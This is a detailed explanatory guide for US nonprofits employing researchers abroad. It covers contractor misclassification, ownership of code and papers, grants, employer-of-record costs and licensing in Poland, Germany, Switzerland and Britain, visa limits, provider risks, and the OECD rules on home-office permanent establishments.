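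US wage law has a separate test for who counts as a contractor. On 19 November 2026, the US Department of Labor (2026) announced a rule, effective from 22 January 2027, that focuses on control and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. It gives more weight to what the parties actually do than to what their contract would allow. The rule does not change the IRS's test and will rarely matter for someone who stays abroad. However, if an employee does covered work in a US state for part of a week, federal wage law protects them for the whole week unless an exemption applies, according to a regulation in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 29. Labor § 29.77*. A misclassified contractor who works while visiting Berkeley could therefore have a claim for that week.

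### What the client owes after reclassification

In Britain, an employer has to account for income tax and National Insurance (social security contributions) through payroll. A client that wrongly treated an employee as self-employed may owe these amounts for past months. Parts of this system may not apply to a foreign client with no presence in Britain, but the worker may then have to make some of the payments.

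Employment rights are a separate question from tax. HMRC's *Employment status factsheet (ES/FS1)* (2022) warns that a person's tax status does not automatically settle their status for other purposes. British law also has an intermediate category, the "worker", with fewer rights than an employee. According to ACCA, an accountancy body, a worker's rights include the minimum wage, paid holiday, rest breaks and sometimes a workplace pension. British workers are entitled to at least 5.6 weeks of paid holiday a year. For someone who charges $65 an hour for a 40-hour week, the holiday pay comes to about $3,640 over three months and $29,120 over two years, before any tax or pension.

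In Poland, a court can rule that a contractor was an employee from the start. The client could then owe holiday pay and unpaid social insurance contributions.

The IRS can also hold a client liable for employment taxes if the client had no reasonable basis for treating someone as a contractor. This mostly applies to work done in the United States, since pay to a nonresident for work abroad does not count as wages for US withholding. The IRS may waive the taxes if the client had a reasonable basis and filed the right forms, but not if it has treated people in similar jobs as employees. A nonprofit with three engineers on its payroll and a fourth on a contract would struggle to get this relief. Even if the contractor is correctly classified, their work abroad may give the nonprofit a permanent establishment, which is a taxable presence in the other country.

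### A three-month contract in Leeds

FAR.AI's advert for a *Technical Ops Specialist (Tools & Systems)* to rebuild its events databases is a useful model. The role is for someone who can work independently, with a possible extension and occasional paid maintenance afterwards. An advert can't establish a worker's employment status, because it doesn't show how they eventually worked.

Suppose another Berkeley nonprofit offers a developer in Leeds a three-month contract to rebuild a database, at $65 an hour for 40 hours a week, on Berkeley time. A nine-to-five day in Berkeley runs from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. in Leeds. The required hours point to employment, and so does the hourly pay, because the developer earns more only by working longer and can't easily lose money. If the nonprofit wouldn't let the developer send a substitute, that would also point to employment.

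Other facts support self-employment. The developer decides how to rebuild the database, the job has a clear end, and events software is not the nonprofit's main business. The developer may take other clients, though a 40-hour week leaves little time for them. Overall, the developer could be classed as either an employee or self-employed, which puts the nonprofit in a poor position.

The nonprofit can improve the arrangement by changing the work as well as the wording. It could offer a fixed price of $33,800, which equals 13 weeks at 40 hours a week and $65 an hour. The developer would earn about $75 an hour if the job took 450 hours, and about $56 if it took 600. The developer could also choose their own hours and correct mistakes at their own expense. These terms would give them some of the risk and freedom of running a business.

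If the contract kept its original terms but ran for two years, the developer would probably spend much of that time on whatever the nonprofit needed next, because a database rebuild shouldn't take that long. Length alone doesn't make someone an employee, but the IRS treats an expectation that the work will continue indefinitely as evidence of employment, and repeated renewals can create that expectation.

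Giving the developer a manager would weaken the developer's contractor status more, even in a three-month contract. A manager can review the finished database without controlling the work. But if the manager assigns tasks every Monday and decides how the developer does them, the nonprofit controls the work, and the developer looks like an employee in all three countries.

Having no other clients matters less by itself, since most freelancers on a three-month, full-time project would have none. It matters more if the contract bans outside work, or if the developer has depended on the nonprofit for two years. If all three changes apply, the nonprofit should employ the developer, normally through an employer of record.

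Operations jobs can be especially hard to turn into projects. Apart Research's *AI Safety Operations Contractor* role is full-time or part-time contract work that includes managing leaders' email and schedules, coordinating events and maintaining internal systems. Unlike a database rebuild, these continuing duties don't end with a finished product. Whether the worker counted as a contractor or an employee would still depend on where they lived and how they worked.

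### Who owns the code and the papers

In Britain, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, while a contractor keeps theirs until they assign it in writing. American law is similar for most software, even if the contract calls the code "work made for hire", because a contractor's work can qualify as that only if it falls into one of a few categories listed in the law.

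Local law can limit an assignment too. Under India's Copyright Act, an assignment that states no duration lasts five years, and one that states no territory covers only India. An assignment can also lapse if the client does not use the rights within a year, unless the contract says otherwise. A Berkeley nonprofit whose American template states no duration could lose its rights to a Bangalore researcher's code after five years. The contract should state that the assignment is worldwide, lasts for the full term of copyright and does not lapse if the rights go unused.

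The contractor should list any code they wrote before the project and license it to the client rather than assign it, since they may need it for other customers. The two sides should also decide whether the assignment of new code takes effect as the contractor writes it, which protects the client if the contractor disappears halfway through, or only when the client pays, which protects the contractor if the client doesn't pay.

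Papers need different terms, because a nonprofit that plans to publish the research openly may not need to own the text. It does need permission to use the text and an agreement about authorship. The researcher should ask for the right to be named as an author if they meet the usual academic standard, and for a time limit on any review before publication. For someone who wants a permanent research job, being unable to publish a paper may be a bigger loss than giving up the copyright in a tool.

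### What the researcher gives up

Self-employed people in Britain are protected against discrimination and have safety protections on a client's premises, according to Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. They don't get sick pay, holiday pay or other employee rights. They aren't protected against unfair dismissal, so the client can end the contract with whatever notice it specifies. In many countries, the client doesn't pay into a contractor's pension either.

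Higher pay can make up for some of this, which is why Timaeus adds 30% to its contractors' rates. But higher pay can't replace proof of employment. A bank may want several years of accounts before it lends to a self-employed person, and immigration officials may count contract work differently from a job. The L-1 visa, for example, requires a year of employment with a related organisation abroad, and time as a contractor normally doesn't count.

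A researcher who expects to apply for a visa should keep every contract, invoice and tax return, and ask for a letter when the work ends that describes what they did, the dates and the hours. The letter should call them a contractor if they were one, because calling them an employee could cause problems with the visa application and give a tax office evidence of misclassification.

### Research grants to individuals

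A funder can also support a researcher abroad with a grant. This suits someone who has their own research plan and needs money and time more than they need a client. The funder can ask the researcher to carry out the project they proposed, spend the money on it, report on the results and return any unspent money.

The funder can't treat the researcher as a member of staff. If a grant requires personal services as a condition of payment, the IRS treats the money as wages, even if the parties call it a stipend or a fellowship. A funder should therefore avoid setting fixed hours, giving weekly assignments or commissioning tools for its own use. It can ask for a report on what the researcher learned, which is a normal condition of a grant, but a report that answers the funder's own questions on the funder's schedule looks more like consulting.

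The funder withholds no US tax from a foreign researcher who stays abroad, whether the money is a genuine grant or a contractor's fee, because both are foreign income. If the researcher spends part of the grant period in the United States, the funder may have to withhold 30% of the US portion. The rate falls to 14% for some visitors, such as a researcher on a J exchange visa with a charity's grant for research in the United States. The researcher's home country may tax the grant as ordinary income, so the researcher should check this before agreeing on an amount.

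An American private foundation generally needs the IRS to approve its selection procedure before it gives individuals grants for study or research, but a public charity doesn't. A small private foundation that has never made such grants may find it quicker to fund a university or nonprofit that can support the researcher.

A grant doesn't help someone who wants to move get a visa, because neither a funder that only sends money nor a contractor's client can normally sponsor them. A grantee who wants to live in London would need either a job at a university or nonprofit or a Global Talent visa.

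## Hiring through an employer of record

Where an organisation has no legal entity in a researcher's country, an employer of record (EOR) can often employ them permanently within a few weeks. For example, a Berkeley nonprofit could use an EOR to employ a Polish researcher who has accepted a job there but wants to stay in Warsaw.

### How the arrangement works

The nonprofit first signs a service agreement with an EOR provider. The agreement sets the fee and requires the nonprofit to pay the cost of employing the researcher. It should also set out how rights in the research will pass to the nonprofit. Often, the nonprofit must also cover the provider's losses if the researcher wins a claim over something the nonprofit did.

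The provider's Polish company then signs an employment contract with the researcher. The nonprofit chooses the salary, job title and start date but isn't a party to the contract, which has to comply with Polish law. Some providers have no company of their own in a given country and pay a local firm to employ people there. The nonprofit should ask whether the provider does this, because the money and the rights in the research would then have to pass through another contract.

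Every month, the nonprofit tells the provider about any bonus, expenses or unpaid leave. The Polish company deducts the researcher's income tax and social insurance, pays the researcher the rest in złoty, and makes the employer's own contributions. The provider bills the nonprofit for all of this plus its fee, often before payday so that it doesn't have to lend the nonprofit the money.

The researcher asks their manager in Berkeley for time off, and the EOR records it. Polish employees get 20 days of paid holiday a year, or 26 once they have ten years of service. A university degree counts as eight of those years, so a graduate who has worked for two years would normally get 26 days, regardless of how many the Berkeley staff get.

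Only the EOR can dismiss the researcher. The nonprofit can ask it to, but the EOR has to give the researcher a written reason and notice. The notice period is two weeks during the first six months of employment, one month from then until three years, and three months after that. If a manager tells the researcher on a call that today is their last day, the employment contract continues, and the researcher has evidence for a claim. The nonprofit should therefore tell the EOR about performance problems early enough to document them.

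The nonprofit still manages the researcher. It sets and reviews the work, decides on raises, controls access to its systems and usually supplies a laptop. It also has to respect Polish limits on working hours, which are easy to overlook when scheduling calls because noon in Berkeley is nine in the evening in Warsaw. Even with an EOR, the researcher's work could still give the nonprofit a permanent establishment in Poland.

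An employer of record (EOR) lets the nonprofit treat the researcher as a colleague, which would be risky with a contractor. Sourcegraph gives people employed through an EOR the same onboarding as its other staff, while most of its contractors skip team-specific training.

### The fee and the rest of the bill

Deel, one of the largest providers, charged $599 per employee per month in August 2026, which it had described in April as a starting price. The fee includes payroll, tax filings and access to HR and legal advice. Gloroots' *Deel Pricing 2026* advertises a smaller provider's fee starting at $199.

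These fees don't include the salary or the employer's taxes and social contributions. The recruitment software company Pin estimates in *Deel pricing* that employer taxes and compulsory benefits add between 13% and 40% to gross pay, depending on the country. Pin doesn't show how it calculated that range, so an employer should ask for a written estimate for the actual salary and country.

Suppose the researcher in Warsaw earns a gross salary of 28,800 złoty a month, which is $8,000 at 3.6 złoty to the dollar. Polish employer contributions usually come to about 20.48% of gross pay. The invoice below also assumes that the provider charges Deel's fee and adds a 2% margin when it converts dollars into złoty.

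| Monthly item | Złoty | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gross salary | 28,800 | 8,000 |
| Employer social contributions (20.48%) | 5,898 | 1,638 |
| Currency margin (2% of the two lines above) | | 193 |
| EOR fee | | 599 |
| **Total** | | **10,430** |

The invoice falls towards the end of the year because Poland stops charging pension and disability contributions once an employee's pay for the year passes a ceiling, which was 282,600 złoty in 2026. This researcher would pass it in October, and the November invoice would be about $9,100. Over a full year the nonprofit would pay roughly $122,300 for a salary of $96,000, or 27% more. If the researcher stays in Poland's workplace savings scheme, the employer has to add at least 1.5% of salary, another $120 a month before the currency margin.

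The EOR fee is about 6% of the yearly total, so the provider with the lowest advertised fee may not be the cheapest. A provider that charged $199 instead of $599 would save the nonprofit $400 a month, but an exchange-rate markup about four percentage points higher would cancel the saving. The nonprofit should ask each provider which exchange rate it uses and how far that is from the market rate on the same day.

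Changes in the exchange rate can also affect the cost by more than the fee. If the dollar fell from 3.6 to 3.3 złoty, the salary and contributions would cost $876 more each month. Sourcegraph sets the exchange rate for new EOR contracts and raises once a year, using the average of the previous twelve months. This keeps pay consistent for people hired in different months, but the employer still needs a reserve for changes in the market rate.

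Providers may also ask for a deposit. If this one asked for a month of salary and contributions, the nonprofit would need about $9,600 at the start. It should check when it would get the deposit back.

Ending the job can be expensive too. Polish employers with at least 20 staff generally owe severance if they dismiss someone for reasons unrelated to that person, such as the end of a grant. This rule would cover a large EOR, though a small nonprofit with its own Polish entity might be exempt. If the grant ran out after fourteen months, the nonprofit would pay a month's notice and a month's severance, about $18,600, plus any unused holiday.

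The nonprofit should compare these costs with what it would pay a contractor fairly. Timaeus adds 30% for contractors, which would raise a $96,000 salary to $124,800, slightly more than the EOR would cost in a normal year. An EOR can look expensive beside a contractor mainly because many clients don't pay contractors enough to cover what they lose by not being employees.

### How the research reaches the client

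Whether the nonprofit owns the researcher's code depends on both the employment contract and the nonprofit's service agreement with the EOR. Under Polish law, the employer owns the economic rights in software that an employee writes as part of the job, unless the employment contract says otherwise. The employer here is the EOR's Polish company, so the nonprofit gets those rights only if the service agreement transfers them.

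For papers and reports, the employer acquires the rights when it accepts the work, and only as far as the purpose of the job requires. EOR staff are unlikely to read a paper on interpretability, so the employment contract should treat the nonprofit's acceptance as the employer's.

Suppose the employment contract has a good confidentiality clause but doesn't mention datasets, while the service agreement transfers "all rights held by the EOR". If Polish law leaves the rights in a dataset with the researcher, the EOR has no rights in it to transfer, and the nonprofit doesn't own it. The nonprofit may only find out when a lab wants to license the data and asks for proof of ownership.

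The transfer of rights can also fail at the second contract. Some service agreements transfer the rights only when the client has paid every invoice, so a dispute over the last bill could leave the EOR owning the rights to the final months of research. If a local partner employs the researcher, the nonprofit needs a third transfer, from the partner to the EOR.

Formal requirements can cause problems even when the contracts contain all the necessary clauses. Polish law requires a copyright transfer to be in writing, with a handwritten or qualified electronic signature, and the contract has to list the kinds of use it covers. An ordinary electronic signature may not be enough. German law treats the client as the employer for inventions that a leased worker makes during an assignment, so the nonprofit may acquire rights to a patentable method and to the code that implements it in different ways.

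The nonprofit should read both contracts before the researcher starts. With the EOR's consent, it can also ask the researcher to sign a short agreement directly with the nonprofit, transferring any rights the other contracts don't cover. This agreement should cover only ownership and confidentiality, because adding pay and hours would make it start to resemble an employment contract with the nonprofit.

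Large providers have standard clauses for all this, and the rights to an employee's work are generally easier to secure than the rights to a contractor's. The wording also matters to the researcher, because a standard confidentiality clause may forbid them to publish anything without the EOR's permission. The contract should therefore let the nonprofit approve papers by itself.

### Staff leasing in Germany

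Many countries regulate companies that employ people in order to hire them out to others, a practice often called staff leasing. Leased workers can be paid less than their permanent colleagues, and the company that controls the work can avoid the duties of an employer. The leasing company may also fail while owing its workers wages.

An EOR has much the same structure as employee leasing. Germany's federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, explains in its *Merkblatt für Leiharbeitnehmerinnen und Leiharbeitnehmer* (2026) that leased workers follow the client's instructions but have no employment contract with it. The leasing company pays them, and the client normally pays the leasing company. Leasing laws don't usually make an exception for good salaries, even though they aren't mainly meant to protect a well-paid researcher who chose to work from home, and an EOR gives that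 researcher more security than a contractor has.

German law bans commercial staff leasing unless the leasing company has a licence, according to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Fachliche Weisungen Arbeitnehmerüberlassungsgesetz (AÜG)* (2019). The agency applies this to leasing within, into and out of Germany. A German EOR would therefore need a licence to employ someone in Munich for the Berkeley nonprofit.

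Section 1 of Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeitnehmerüberlassungsgesetz (AÜG)* also limits how long a leasing company can assign the same person to the same client. The limit is normally eighteen months in a row, though collective agreements can set a different one. After that, the law can make the client the employer, unless the worker formally chooses to stay with the leasing company. The nonprofit can therefore use an EOR to start employing a permanent researcher in Munich, but it should decide within the first year how it will employ them afterwards.

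Germany also forbids a client to lease a leased worker to someone else. A nonprofit that sent the researcher in Munich to work under a lab's instructions for several weeks could be breaking this rule. The maximum fine is €30,000, according to the agency's 2019 instructions. The rule is also a reason to avoid a provider that relies on a local partner in Germany, because a leasing company can lease out only people it employs.

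The agency treats remote work from outside Germany separately and has changed its position on it twice. Its 2019 instructions required no licence if a foreign company leased someone to a German client and that person worked only abroad. In October 2024 it began to require one if the client used the results in Germany, according to *Die Bundesagentur für Arbeit rudert zurück* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Loschelder. A Berlin institute could then no longer safely employ a researcher in Bangalore through an Indian EOR that had no German licence.

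Lawyers objected that Germany was regulating work done in other countries. KPMG Law's *Employer of Record now not subject to authorization after all* (2025) found no recognisable legal basis for the change. The agency reversed the change from 1 October 2025. Under Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202509010 vom 18.09.2025* (2025), no licence is required for leased workers who work only remotely from abroad. The agency replaced that instruction in July 2026. The summary in Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 202606008 vom 11.06.2026* (2026) lists changes to automation and inspections, as well as new case law, but no change on remote work.

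"Exclusively" is a strict condition. Loschelder warns that even one business trip to Germany could lead the authorities to treat the whole employment as illegal leasing, which could result in fines or a legally imposed employment contract between worker and client. The Berlin institute should therefore get advice before it invites its Bangalore researcher to a staff retreat. Loschelder also advises clients to make sure that the EOR really acts as an employer, for example by handling hiring, pay and personnel management, instead of just lending its name.

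The Warsaw researcher may face a limit as well. In Poland, a temporary agency worker can work for the same client for no more than eighteen months in any three years. Before promising a permanent job through an EOR, the nonprofit should ask the provider in writing whether it considers the arrangement temporary agency work and, if so, what will happen after eighteen months.

### Switzerland and Britain

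Switzerland bans staff leasing from abroad. According to a directive by SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, the ban also covers companies from the European Union, because Switzerland's free movement agreement with the EU excludes staff leasing. The Swiss federal government likewise tells agencies that supply care staff that they need a registered office in Switzerland, or the authorities will assume that they are illegally leasing people from abroad.

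A Berkeley nonprofit that wants to employ someone in Zurich needs an EOR with a licensed Swiss company. The nonprofit should ask to see the licence rather than rely on a provider's claim to cover Switzerland. The law firm Fragomen explained in January 2026 that the Swiss authorities look at who controls the work from day to day, so calling the arrangement consulting won't avoid the rule.

The licence is also fairly expensive to get. *Employer of Record (EOR)* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Bär & Karrer, gives a minimum deposit of 50,000 Swiss francs for leasing within Switzerland, rising to at least 100,000 for leasing to clients abroad. The deposit secures the workers' wages, according to the Swiss legal site MyRight, so some money is set aside for the researcher if the EOR fails. The authorities also check the leasing company's model contracts before licensing it.

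The arrangement is much simpler in Britain if the researcher already has the right to work there. Most companies that supply staff don't need a licence, and assignments have no general time limit. After twelve weeks, agency workers can claim the same basic pay and holiday as people the client hired directly. A nonprofit that already pays everyone on one scale should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

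Sanctions can rule out hiring in a country even if its employment law is simple. A Sourcegraph policy from about 2022 excluded Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Crimea, and required a separate decision for anyone in China, Russia or Ukraine. Sanctions have changed since then, so a nonprofit that wants to hire in one of these places should check the current rules as well as its provider's list.

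### An EOR does not solve the visa problem

A job with an EOR in Warsaw gives the researcher no right to enter or work in the United States. If they want to move to Berkeley, the nonprofit has to petition for a visa as it would for any other candidate. A year on the EOR's payroll is also a poor basis for an L-1 transfer, because the EOR and the nonprofit are not related companies.

Hiring is harder when the researcher wants to move to a third country, such as the Indian citizen who could move to London. An EOR with a British company can't sponsor their visa for a permanent research job under the nonprofit's direction.

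British sponsorship depends on a direct relationship between the sponsor and the worker, according to the Home Office's *Sponsor guidance Part 1* (2026). This matters because sponsors have to report unauthorised absences and changes to a worker's role or salary, and an employer of record would know about many of these only if the client told it. The Home Office treats arrangements that get around its rules as abuse and can act against the sponsor and its partners.

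Under the guidance's section on employment agencies and third parties, a company cannot sponsor someone and then supply them to another organisation as labour, even if the contracts between them are genuine (see the law firm DavidsonMorris' article *Can Recruitment Agencies Sponsor Workers for Clients?*). If the Home Office later discovers such an arrangement, the company can lose its sponsor licence, which would put everyone else it sponsors at risk.

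A sponsor can still send its own employee to work on a client's project. According to Mondaq's *Sponsoring workers as an employment agency or third party employer*, the work has to be a time-limited service or project, and the sponsor has to control the worker's duties, salary and results. A consultancy that sends an engineer to a nonprofit for four months to build a testing tool might qualify. An EOR that only runs payroll for a researcher on the nonprofit's team would not qualify.

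An EOR can employ a London researcher who has a Global Talent visa, settled status or a British passport, because none of them needs a sponsor. To hire anyone else, the nonprofit needs its own licensed British entity or a partner, such as a university, that would really employ the researcher and direct their work.

The rules in Switzerland have a similar effect. Fragomen says a Swiss EOR cannot recruit people from outside the EU and its associated countries if they still live abroad. It can employ Swiss citizens, Europeans with free movement rights, and foreigners whose permits let them change jobs and employers freely. The Chinese citizen finishing a doctorate in Zurich could therefore work through an EOR only if their permit allowed such changes, and student permits generally don't.

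The rules in these two countries don't rule out visa sponsorship by an EOR elsewhere. Before advertising the job, the nonprofit should ask the provider which visa it would use, whether it has sponsored that visa for a client's staff before, and whether the immigration authority knows that someone other than the provider directs the work. Sourcegraph warns its managers that finding another solution may take several months if the provider cannot sponsor.

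### The provider as a risk

An EOR holds personal information about the researcher, including their passport, bank details, salary and sick leave. Even a list of names and job titles could help someone target a safety organisation's staff. The nonprofit should find out where the provider stores the data, who can see it and how soon the provider would report a breach. It should also avoid giving the EOR details that payroll doesn't need, such as the name of an unreleased model in a job description.

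Clients of any provider should also ask whether it trains AI models on their payroll records, and get the answer into the contract. Bramwell (2026), in *Deel Launches AI Lab and LLMs*, reports that Deel has opened a lab to evaluate and train models and has released its own family of language models for global work, though this doesn't mean that Deel trains them on its clients' payroll records.

Deel is also in a long legal fight with Rippling, which sells competing payroll and HR software. Rippling sued in March 2025, alleging that Deel had paid a Rippling employee, Keith O'Brien, to pass on confidential information. Deel denies this and sued Rippling for defamation in Delaware, arguing that Rippling had pressured O'Brien into telling a false story, according to Claims Journal's *Deel Sues Rippling for Defamation, Escalates Silicon Valley Feud* (2025).

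In January 2026, the US Justice Department was reportedly also investigating the spying allegations (PYMNTS, *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling*). The following month, federal judge Charles Breyer let Rippling's racketeering and trade secret claims go ahead (Bloomberg Government, *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel*, 2026). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support the claims if they were true.

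Breyer ruled against Deel again on 25 September 2026. He refused to block O'Brien's testimony or reconsider his February decision, and he sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). He let Deel pursue some of its claims that Rippling had misled clients with false advertising. No court had decided by then whether the spying took place.

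The case is about information that one provider allegedly took from another, so it is little evidence of whether Deel pays people correctly. The September ruling would not have required the Future of Life Foundation, which named Deel as its EOR in 2025, to move its staff. A nonprofit choosing a provider now might still reasonably count the allegations against Deel, since it would be trusting the company with confidential information. It also has reason to consider what would happen if a judgment, a criminal case or ordinary financial trouble disrupted the service.

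The researcher has more to lose from a disruption than the nonprofit. If the provider closes its Polish company, the researcher loses their legal employer, even though the nonprofit still wants the work. They would need a new contract with another EOR and might lose the length of service that determines their notice period. The service agreement should require the provider to give several months' warning before it leaves a country and to cooperate with a transfer. The nonprofit can also ask the new EOR to recognise the earlier service in its contract.

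A large provider with its own local companies may be less likely to disappear than a cheap one that depends on partners. Employing someone directly also has risks, since a small nonprofit can easily make payroll mistakes in an unfamiliar country. Whichever provider it uses, the nonprofit should keep its own copies of the contracts and enough cash for one extra month's salary. The researcher should save every payslip somewhere other than the provider's website.

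## When a remote researcher creates a tax presence abroad

A researcher who works from home in another country can give their employer a permanent establishment there, which is a presence substantial enough, under a tax treaty, for that country to tax the employer's business profits. Treaties usually define it as a fixed place of business through which an organisation carries on all or part of its business. A branch office qualifies, and a researcher's home might too, because the employer doesn't have to own or rent the place and the researcher can do the employer's main work there.

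Under the US-Poland tax treaty, Poland can tax a Berkeley nonprofit's business profits only if the nonprofit has a permanent establishment in Poland, and then only the profits that belong to that establishment. Even without one, the nonprofit may have duties related to the researcher's own income tax and social insurance.

### The OECD's rules on working from home

Most tax treaties follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD also publishes a commentary on how to interpret the model. The commentary used to give great weight to whether the employer required the person to work from home, for example by not providing an office. In November 2025 the OECD (2025) replaced that guidance with new paragraphs 44.1 to 44.21, which cover people's homes and similar private places, such as holiday rentals.

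The place has to be fixed, which depends on how long and how regularly the person works there. In the OECD's Example A, an employee stays on after a holiday abroad and works from a rented place for three months, and that place is not fixed. But a home where someone works one or two days a week all year is, so a permanent remote researcher will almost always meet this condition.

A home is generally not a place of business if the person works there for less than 50% of their total working time for the organisation over any twelve-month period that begins or ends in the tax year. The person's actual conduct matters more than the terms of their contract.

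The OECD expects few exceptions below 50%, and one of its officials has called a result under that threshold "the end of the story". The tax lawyer Juan Manuel Vázquez disagrees in *Unpacking the Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance under the 2025 Update* (2026), because the wording still allows a tax office to find an exception. He also points out that the OECD does not explain how to count holidays, leave or partial days. An employer may not know the twelve-month total until after it should have registered.

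At 50% or more, the main consideration is whether the organisation has a commercial reason for the person to be in that country. It has one if the person's presence there itself helps the organisation carry on its business. Under paragraph 44.15, letting someone work from home solely to obtain or retain their services, or solely to save money on things like office rent, is not a commercial reason. This favours most employers that hire abroad because they want a particular researcher.

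But the exception is narrow, because one commercial reason is enough to rule it out, even if the employer also has other reasons. Under paragraph 44.17, there may be a commercial reason if the person's location makes it easier, for example, to meet customers, find new business, collaborate with other organisations, meet university staff regularly about relevant research, or interact with colleagues. The last two are ordinary parts of a researcher's job.

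Without a commercial reason, the home is not a place of business unless other facts indicate otherwise. Vázquez criticises this exception as an escape valve for tax offices because the OECD gives no example of such facts. He still considers the new test better than the old one, which employers could manipulate by changing how they described the arrangement.

Even a fixed place of business is not a permanent establishment if the work done there is only preparatory or auxiliary, meaning it supports the main business without being a central part of it. The OECD does not explain how this applies to people working from home. A 2023 agreement between Belgium and the Netherlands, which Vázquez describes, treats human resources, IT support and internal accounting as auxiliary. A nonprofit's bookkeeper could probably rely on a rule like that, but a researcher would find it much harder if research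 is the nonprofit's main work.

### One researcher in Warsaw

Suppose a Berkeley nonprofit has one researcher in Warsaw, who works full time from home and talks to colleagues by video. The nonprofit has no clients, partners or other staff in Poland. It has no preference between Warsaw and Lisbon, and would rather have the researcher in Berkeley.

The home is a fixed place, and the researcher works there for far more than half of their time. But the nonprofit lets them work in Warsaw only because it wants to employ them, which is not a commercial reason under paragraph 44.15. Under the OECD's approach, the home would normally not be a permanent establishment, so the nonprofit would not need to argue that the research was auxiliary.

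When the OECD wrote these paragraphs, it had in mind people who choose to work abroad for personal reasons, and it did not mention visas. Someone who cannot get a US visa has not made quite the same choice, but in both cases the employer wants the person and accepts the location. A visa petition or an advert for a job in Berkeley would be useful evidence of this. An advert for someone "based in Central Europe to build our partnerships there" would be evidence against it.

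The OECD's Example D supports the same result. An employee works from home 60% of the time and serves clients in several countries remotely. Once a quarter, he visits a client in his own country for a day. The OECD considers these visits too occasional to count as a commercial reason, so his home is not a permanent establishment. A Warsaw researcher who gave a talk at a local university every few months would be in a similar position.

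The time difference could change the answer. In Example E, an employee works almost entirely from home and serves customers in other time zones during hours that would be inconvenient for staff elsewhere. The OECD finds a commercial reason for her to work there, even though she never meets a customer. If the Berkeley nonprofit tested models for a lab and relied on the Warsaw researcher to answer the lab's urgent questions overnight, it could also have a commercial reason for the researcher to work from Warsaw.

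A different time zone does not by itself create a tax presence, and for most research teams the nine-hour difference between Berkeley and Warsaw is a nuisance. Vázquez argues that time zones should matter only where the employer clearly benefits from them, and he doubts that round-the-clock service justifies taxing an organisation in a country where it has no customers and only one employee with a laptop. His objection seems fair, but a nonprofit that advertises overnight cover should not count on a tax office agreeing.

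A founder who ran the nonprofit from Warsaw would be more likely to create a permanent establishment there than an ordinary researcher would. Paragraph 44.20 treats people differently if they are the only or primary person conducting an organisation's business. In its example, a consultant creates a permanent establishment by running her own firm from a home abroad.

### Weekly meetings with a university group

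Now suppose the researcher starts meeting a group at a Warsaw university every week to plan joint experiments. The nonprofit needs the group's expertise, and the researcher lives close enough to visit. These meetings closely match the university meetings in paragraph 44.17, so the nonprofit probably has a commercial reason for the researcher to be in Poland.

The nonprofit's original motive for hiring the researcher is no longer decisive, because a tax office looks at the facts of the period in question. By then, the nonprofit is letting the researcher work in Warsaw partly because of the university. The closest comparison is Example C, in which an employee works from home 80% of the time and regularly visits clients in the same country. The OECD treats his home as a permanent establishment.

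The details of the meetings matter. If the researcher attends a public seminar out of personal interest, the nonprofit's business barely depends on it. If all the meetings take place by video and would work equally well from Berkeley, living in Warsaw does not make them easier. Vázquez notes that almost every activity in the OECD's list involves meeting in person, but that the text does not settle how to treat virtual contact. The text also does not say where the line falls between quarterly visits, which are too occasional, and regular ones, so nobody can say with confidence what happens if the researcher visits the university every two months.

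The nonprofit usually shouldn't tell the researcher to stay away from the university. Doing so could avoid some of this risk, but a useful collaboration may be worth far more than the tax. The nonprofit should get Polish tax advice before the meetings become regular, and keep a short record of what the meetings are for.

### A second researcher in the same city

Suppose instead there is no university group, but the nonprofit hires a second researcher in Warsaw. If each works separately with people in Berkeley, the nonprofit can still argue that it hired both solely for their skills. Under paragraph 44.18, a colleague in the same country does not automatically create a commercial reason.

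If the two meet twice a week to run experiments together, the argument is much weaker, because interaction with colleagues is on the OECD's list and each researcher's presence now helps the other do the nonprofit's work. A nonprofit that chose the second candidate because the first already lived in Warsaw would have a clear commercial reason. The list also covers interaction with colleagues elsewhere in the same region, so a nonprofit with a London office should be careful about hiring someone in Warsaw because they can visit London regularly.

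Vázquez criticises the OECD for not explaining whether a tax office should assess several home workers separately or together. Five researchers who each fall just short of the test might meet it if their activities were combined.

If the nonprofit rented a room for the two researchers, the home-working rules would no longer apply, because a workplace that the organisation rents falls under the ordinary test for a fixed place of business. The nonprofit would then have an office in Poland and could hardly argue that its location was a private matter. Renting a room for the four researchers in Bangalore would raise the same issue.

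### The treaty with Poland is from 1974

So far the Warsaw example has followed the OECD's new commentary, but a Polish tax office would apply Poland's treaty with the United States. The two countries signed it in 1974, and it came into force in 1976, according to the IRS's *United States – Poland Income Tax Convention* (1974). They signed a new treaty in February 2013, which Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation (2014) expected to replace the old one once ratified. Smiley's *The U.S. – Poland Income Tax Treaty* (2024) discusses why the Senate had still not approved it almost a decade later. No tax treaty had reached the Senate's ratification stage since June 2023, according to PwC's *Signing of Protocol to US-Croatia treaty suggests significant development* (May 2026), so the 1974 treaty still applied at that point.

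The treaty's basic definition of a permanent establishment is close to the OECD's, but it is unclear whether commentary from 2025 can change the meaning of a treaty half a century older. OECD officials think tax authorities can apply the new guidance to existing treaties immediately. Vázquez thinks they generally should not, because the commercial-reason test is a real change of policy that the countries did not agree to when they signed. He makes an exception for treaties that expressly adopt the current version of the commentary, if the countries' constitutions allow this.

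Vázquez has the better legal argument, particularly for this treaty, since Poland did not join the OECD until 1996. But a tax office may well use the new text anyway, because it is more detailed than anything else available. The older approach might not help the nonprofit either. According to Vázquez, Poland used to focus on whether the employer supplied equipment such as a laptop, which almost every employer of a remote researcher does.

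The 1974 treaty has one clause that could help a research organisation, which excludes places used only for "scientific research, or for similar activities which have a preparatory or auxiliary character". This could be read as covering all scientific research, but "similar activities" suggests that the research must also be preparatory or auxiliary, as it would be for a manufacturer that runs a small laboratory to support its factories. The Treasury Department's *Technical Explanation of the Convention Between the Government of the United States* (1975) repeats the clause without resolving this. A nonprofit whose main activity is research could reasonably argue for the broader reading, but planning around it would be risky.

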